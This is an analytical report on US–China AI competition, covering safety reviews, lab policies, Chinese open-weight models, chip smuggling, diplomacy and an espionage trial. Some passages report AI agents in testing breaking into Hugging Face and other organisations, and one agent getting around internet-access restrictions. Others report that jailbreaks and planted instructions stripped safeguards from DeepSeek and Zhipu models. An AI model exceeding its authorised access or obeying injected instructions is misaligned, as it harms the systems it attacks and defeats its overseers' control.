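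The AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the race as its main argument for deregulation. Vice President JD Vance has similarly argued that if Americans paused AI for safety's sake, they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI from the People's Republic of China). But the plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks, as Arbel and Tokson point out. That would not help any laboratory train a model sooner, and the administration would probably have wanted it even without a Chinese rival.

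### The review that Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026 an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, made the administration more interested in safety testing. Anthropic said the model could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace, and in April the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting about it. The White House then drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release.

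On 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump postponed an executive order on AI security. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to put that lead at risk. He feared that the order could have been "a blocker". One draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). The National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

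This is the clearest case of an American president giving up a safety measure and citing the race. But less than two weeks later he revived it with an order asking companies to allow up to 30 days of government review (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies may decline, and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

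The lead over China can hardly have changed in those two weeks. Worry about China could explain, at most, the cut from 90 days to 30, and the companies had also asked for a shorter review. Because the scheme was voluntary, a company that took part could also fall behind an American competitor that did not. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who has advised a Senate committee on AI policy, told the Los Angeles Times that the administration contained competing factions. Trump may have shortened the review to protect the national lead, to satisfy the industry or to settle an internal quarrel, and he did not say in his statement which mattered most.

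### Trump's statements from September to November

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump said in Ireland that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The same month he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

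Someone who believes the dangers are imaginary would reject costly safety rules even if China had no AI industry. Trump's remarks therefore do not show that rivalry stopped him from acting on a risk he took seriously.

By November he sounded more flexible. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told CBS he did not "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. (China does have extensive AI regulation.) The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, which explains his change of tone better than a change in the lead, since he claimed in both months that the United States was ahead of China.

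He continued to oppose international rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four commitments. Each company will:

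- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor assess them;
- set up an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

None of these commitments depends on what China does. They also omit the review period and the government power over releases that Trump had objected to in May. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that companies do not have to tell regulators about the problems they find. The accord says only that turning the commitments into law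 may make sense "over time".

The administration thus uses the race argument to oppose delay and government control, but not all safety work. The formal models predict the same pattern, because in them a race reduces only the precautions that slow developers down. A general dislike of regulation would also produce this pattern. At the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

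On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. The force, which is not a regulator, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027.

### How companies have used the China argument

Companies were warning about Chinese competition before most politicians had heard of AGI. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, warned that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors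 get ahead.

The argument then became common in campaigns against safety rules:

- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.
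- In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, to support candidates who favour AI. It raised over $100 million, and one of its stated aims was to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

Companies have also cited rivalry with China to support requests unrelated to safety. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and at least once in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Amodei cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia cites the race as a reason not to.

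Transformer is not a neutral observer of this lobbying, because its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, but the advertisements and submissions are public. They show that companies expected the argument to work, but not that it changed anyone's decision. The Action Plan included faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI, as OpenAI had asked. But several of Trump's AI officials came from the same circle of investors and companies, and may already have supported these measures.

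### What safety rules would cost

If safety rules cost very little, they cannot do much to help China catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from November 2025, tries to estimate the cost. It considers laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly ask the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test for abilities that could cause mass casualties. The estimate has three steps:

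1. Two non-profits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year.
2. A large company pays higher salaries, so the tests might cost it $25 million.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth.

The essay reports that people who work at AI laboratories expected most of the cost to come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs instead. It allows another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits. With that 2 percent set aside, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

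The author supports AI safety rules, and the price of GPT-6 was a guess. If a training run cost only $1 billion, the same $25 million would be 2.5 percent of it. The harder objection is delay. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Sacks has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

The essay equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. On that basis, making training 2 percent more expensive sets a company back by three to six days. Waiting for a government review could take far longer:

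| Cause of delay | Length | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 2 percent | 3–6 days | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Review period some companies wanted in May 2026 | 14 days | 8% | 5% |
| Maximum review in the June 2026 order | 30 days | 16% | 11% |
| Maximum review in the May 2026 draft | 90 days | 49% | 33% |

These shares are for the worst case, in which a review delays all later progress by its full length. While officials examine a finished model, its developer can use it internally and train the next one. The company mostly loses revenue and experience with customers. Its competitors are also held back, because they cannot train on the outputs of an unreleased model. A rule that stopped training itself would set the developer back much more. The essay accepts that the China argument would become relevant if the rules were strong enough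 to slow American AI substantially.

Chip sales could matter more than any of these rules. The essay cites an analysis in which selling advanced chips to China cuts America's compute advantage to about 2 times, down from somewhere between 10 and 30 times. It accuses Sacks of fighting safety rules in the name of the race while working to dismantle export controls. Sacks answers that America wins when the world runs on American technology, so selling chips is a way of competing. That makes his position on exports consistent. But if market share decides the race, a gap of a few months between the best models matters less, and so does a month spent on safety testing.

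### What the companies' policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It also requires safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capability.

The framework also covers a competitor that develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

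- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

The clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer" without naming a country, so it would apply equally to a careless release in San Francisco or in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

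The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). If every company adopted it, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer, which is close to what Rendall and colleagues fear. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, go further and argue that the framework as a whole guarantees no protective measures. In the clause's defence, a company that had promised never to respond to a reckless competitor might abandon its policy when one appeared. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but does not show that it has decided to do so. If OpenAI uses the clause, the required announcement will be good evidence that rivalry lowered a safeguard, and will probably show whose conduct was responsible.

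Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This is stronger evidence that competition weakens safety commitments than OpenAI's clause is. But the condition, as Semafor reported it, concerns competitors in general, and a leading American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company.

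### Pauses despite the race

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

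In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

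These pauses are evidence against the strong claim that nobody in a race can stop. Each followed a failure in the company's own systems, which suggests that the companies paused for safety and not because of news from China. They did not need China to stop too. If the lead is six to nine months, a two-week pause uses up 5 to 8 percent of it. OpenAI took a larger risk in September, when it said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

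However, the pauses do not show what the companies would do if a Chinese developer were a few weeks behind them. The summer pauses overlapped, so each company lost less ground to the other. After agents had broken into real organisations, carrying on could also have brought lawsuits and regulation, so stopping may have been the better choice even for a company that cared only about winning.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

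Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more than temporary pauses. He wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what uncontrolled agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

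1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" among American competitors. He also argues that if the democracies slow down by themselves by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants tighter chip controls and stronger measures against unauthorised distillation, to lengthen that lead.

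Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours puts the American lead over China at about six and a half months. American companies would finish about five and a half months behind if they took an extra year and China did not slow down. If only the democracies slowed down, they could therefore get roughly half of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for before losing their lead.

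That calculation treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis arguing that China's advances depend heavily on the pace in the United States, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If that is right, the limit is looser than Amodei assumes, although a follower could still close part of the gap by continuing to learn from existing models.

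Nobody seems to know how long a lead the United States would need before slowing down. When Qian put that question to people in Washington who wanted a longer lead first, none had a clear answer, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Trump argues against new rules because America is ahead, and Sacks because it is only slightly ahead, so between the two arguments a lead of any size becomes a reason to keep going.

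Other critics doubt Amodei's account of the rivalry itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the race as a handful of American companies competing for customers and investors. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not think the industry should regulate itself.

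The companies' response gives Karpf's description some support. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown. Companies that feared each other would welcome one, but they would have little reason to want it if they feared only China. They may also have feared the technology itself, or preferred rules they could help write.

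Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that by late October plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but the firm thinks even those meetings may raise antitrust concerns. American companies that coordinate could therefore face antitrust problems at home long before they had used up their lead over China.

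## What China and other lagging countries have done

China has tried most of the options open to a lagging country. Its developers publish their models' weights, its government pushes factories and offices to adopt AI, and its companies look abroad for chips they cannot get at home. American officials accuse some Chinese developers of copying American models. China has also begun to bargain with the United States over AI risks. There is no well-documented case of China sabotaging an American AI project, although successful covert sabotage would leave little evidence.

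### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's official plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI. In 2017 the government aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The latest five-year plan treats AI as a way to upgrade industry and calls for self-reliance in chips and computing power. Beijing also wants to spread AI through the economy, science and government under the label "AI+". JPMorganChase concludes that China is betting on adoption at scale, unlike the United States, which is focusing on building the most capable models.

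Wide adoption could also improve Chinese AI. Factories and robots running on cheap open models produce specialised data that American companies may find hard to match, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). This data should help most with robots and manufacturing, and less with the automated AI research that Aschenbrenner expects to decide the race.

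The researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing to build AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. They also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

The heads of China's leading AI companies describe a more ambitious goal. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company aimed to build AGI and that it was short of advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and later that year he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that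 American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

A sceptic can treat the executives' statements as advertising, since Alibaba sells the computing that AGI would need. Someone who thinks China is racing can answer that its companies spend less because American rules keep the best chips from them. The five-year plan is also inconclusive, because a country would want more chips and computing power whether it was aiming for AGI or better factories.

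Chip purchases are more informative. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would be decisive, would want its companies to buy every good chip they could. Yet Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks the Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

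Bessent had a reason to play down sales that many people in Washington oppose, and Chinese buyers may doubt that the supply would last. But accepting slower progress now in exchange for independence later makes more sense in a long contest than in a sprint. The evidence best fits the view that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI but the state is not yet racing for it. Aschenbrenner's prediction about what Beijing will do once it takes AGI seriously has not been tested yet.

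### Giving models away

Beijing supports open-weight models to limit the damage from American chip bans, build up its own chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Publishing weights suits a country short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own computers.

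*Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published on 20 November 2026, examines how American companies use these models. The committees took three companies as case studies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* give the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
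- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could take six months to replace one model that sits inside a larger system, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

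The best figure for American use of Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share was therefore more than 30 percent. The committees think such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it excludes models that companies run themselves. But it could also overstate their use, because it excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's users are more likely than most to shop around for a cheap model.

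The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner regard open-weight release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. China's State Council ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds and subsidised compute help developers survive heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees see this as the start of a second phase, in which China profits from the dependence it has created.

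They compare this with the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks. Congress later spent $5 billion to replace that equipment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, agrees. He told Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that China is using state policy and capital to kill off competition, as it has in other industries.

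But American companies would have good reasons to use these models even if Beijing had no plan. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) as Chinese ones, and Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility".

The developers also have commercial motives for releasing open-weight models, and Meta has done so in the United States for years without Chinese government support. Competition also pushes Chinese companies to open their models. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to release weights after DeepSeek's success, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

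State support and commercial motives can work together, and the new licences fit both explanations. The two would conflict if Beijing stopped a Chinese company from publishing a model, or wanted a model published that the company preferred to charge for. So far the state has mostly let companies publish. When Moonshot released the full weights of a powerful model in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed it. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered" controls, and the House committees cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

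Such a restriction would give China less leverage than the comparison with Huawei implies, because China cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded. The company would lose access to later versions, which matters more if the models keep improving quickly and nobody else offers a good substitute.

The security risks are real but not unique to Chinese models. The committees cite an attacker in South Korea who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used an open Chinese model to defend itself because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts to use them, its chief executive told the UN Security Council (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI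 guardrails*).

In Gan's model, a free rival that made first place less profitable would slow the leaders down. There is little sign of this yet. The committees want a national programme to build American open-weight models, and the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Both responses aim to win back customers, and neither would slow AI development.

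### The search for compute

China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make frontier chips in the quantity or quality it wants, according to the House Select Committee on China. Its companies have looked for compute from Chinese chip factories, data centres abroad and the black market.

Chinese chips are good enough for some serious work. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. In May 2026 JPMorganChase judged V4 to be behind the frontier but ahead of American open-source models.

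For Chinese companies, renting computing power is easier than building their own. They can use chips in a third country over the internet, without bringing the chips into China. American export controls focused on where chips went, which left much of this business legal. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such remote access.

Smuggling chips is profitable. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Prosecutors said the scheme involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips.

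The total number of AI chips smuggled into China is much harder to know. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that it was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would matter to a few companies, while the high end would be a large part of China's supply.

The US government is investigating Alice Huang, a businesswoman linked to the company Megaspeed International, over possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign ministry has called separate accusations that she is a spy "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

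Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more compute than they can get legally. They could want it for AGI or for existing products, since a company that serves millions of chatbot users needs the same chips.

### Whether Chinese developers cut safety

China has imposed rules on generative AI while its companies were behind. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. These requirements can delay a launch. They do not fit well with the idea that falling behind makes a country reckless, which predicts that China would have few safety rules and that its developers would take few precautions.

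However, many of the checks concern political content and do more to protect the Communist Party than to prevent a catastrophe. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, similar in purpose to those of American companies. But in the same month, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, an F in its safety index. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each received a D. The index partly measures openness, because it rewards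 companies for publishing their policies, which is less common in China.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they were given. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, but outsiders can repeat such tests on the DeepSeek model because its weights are public.

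By 2026 the models were more capable, so weak safeguards mattered more. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. The model at first refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but testers cut that to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

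Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so an American open-weight model would have a similar weakness. CNAS (2026) argues that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as how far behind they are. A model six months behind the frontier can still be dangerous if nobody can withdraw it.

The tests support the claim that DeepSeek took fewer precautions than the leading American developers, but they do not show that it did so because it was behind. DeepSeek was also smaller, had less experience with safety research and published its weights, any of which might explain the difference. A better study would follow the same developers over time to see whether their safeguards weaken when the gap widens and improve when it narrows.

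### Bargaining with the United States

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Biden was president. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, later discussed AI themselves. In July 2026 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

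In September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, despite the Geneva talks. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, before he met Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control".

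Their governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together, and they are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

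On 10 November Bessent described a wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. Six days later the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips, which China opposed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). The next day Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details.

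| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agreed in September | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | AI under human control, with no specific military limits |
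| Further rules, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", details not announced | Closer cooperation on AI safety risks |

The military agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, so it would be more useful if both sides kept to it, but compliance is also harder to check.

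None of this would slow AI development. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement requires each side to see whether the other is racing. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, and a government would be unlikely to report a breakthrough by its companies. But the channel could reduce the risk of war, for example if an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid without anyone ordering it to.

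Looser American chip controls would help China catch up, and they were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. The United States has moved the other way, and Bessent says American companies must keep their lead whatever the two countries agree about military AI.

Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Their trade truce is due for renewal on 10 January. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubts that summits will change much, because he thinks the United States has already chosen strategic competition.

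### What other countries have chosen

The Gulf states have gone furthest in allying with the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners planned to build a data centre. The Emirates offered money, land and energy in return for access to American chips. G42, the main Emirati AI company, had already cut ties with Chinese suppliers to reassure Washington. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, Humain, to pursue similar deals.

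Europe has tried to regulate AI and build it at the same time. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. In 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Both the United States and China need the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Dutch government, under American pressure, restricts their sale to China.

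South Korea and Japan are American allies with important positions in the chip supply chain. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips require. In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to compete to build a national AI model, so that the country would not depend entirely on foreign ones. Japan passed a law the same year that promotes AI and sets no penalties for developers. It also subsidises Rapidus, a company trying to make advanced chips.

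India has concentrated on access to AI and its use. In 2024 its government approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion, much of it to provide cheap compute to researchers and start-ups. That is a tiny amount compared with American spending, but it could support models for Indian languages and public services even if India doesn't try to reach the frontier.

Many poorer countries have reason to want the same thing, and China is courting them. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Countries in Pakistan's position may see American export controls as a more immediate problem than losing control of superintelligence.

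Russia has the fewest options. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but sanctions have since cut Russia off from the best chips, and many of its engineers have left. Sber and Yandex, two Russian companies, build models mainly for Russian users. In early 2025 Putin told his government to work more closely with China on AI. Russia still has its nuclear arsenal, which by Fearon's argument protects it even if it loses the AI race. Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

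## Espionage and trade-secret cases

Copying can spare a lagging country years of work. Criminal trials give the most detailed public accounts of how people steal a company's secrets. A conviction is stronger evidence than an official's accusation, because the defence can challenge the evidence and the jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. But a conviction covers only what one defendant did. The number of convictions is also a poor guide to the amount of theft, because only thieves who are caught can be convicted.

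### What an American court must find

US law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. For either offence, the defendant must knowingly have taken, copied or received a trade secret. This means information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The offences differ mainly in whom the thief means to help:

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
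|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| What the thief must intend or know | That someone else will gain economically and the owner will suffer | That the theft will benefit the foreign body |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. Someone who steals only to enrich a private Chinese start-up has therefore committed theft but not economic espionage. But the foreign government does not have to know about the crime. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in the case of Linwei Ding that the government need not have "sponsored or coordinated" the theft, Courthouse News reported. A jury later found Ding guilty, which was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

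### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He copied their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

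The documents described Google's own AI chips, the machines it built around another company's chips, a network card that moves data quickly between computers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secret, none of which is model weights. A competitor could use the documents to build a better data centre, but not to run Google's models.

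Published figures for the size of the theft differ because they measure different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents, about 8 percent, contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The figure of 2,000 pages in many news reports probably refers to these 105 documents.

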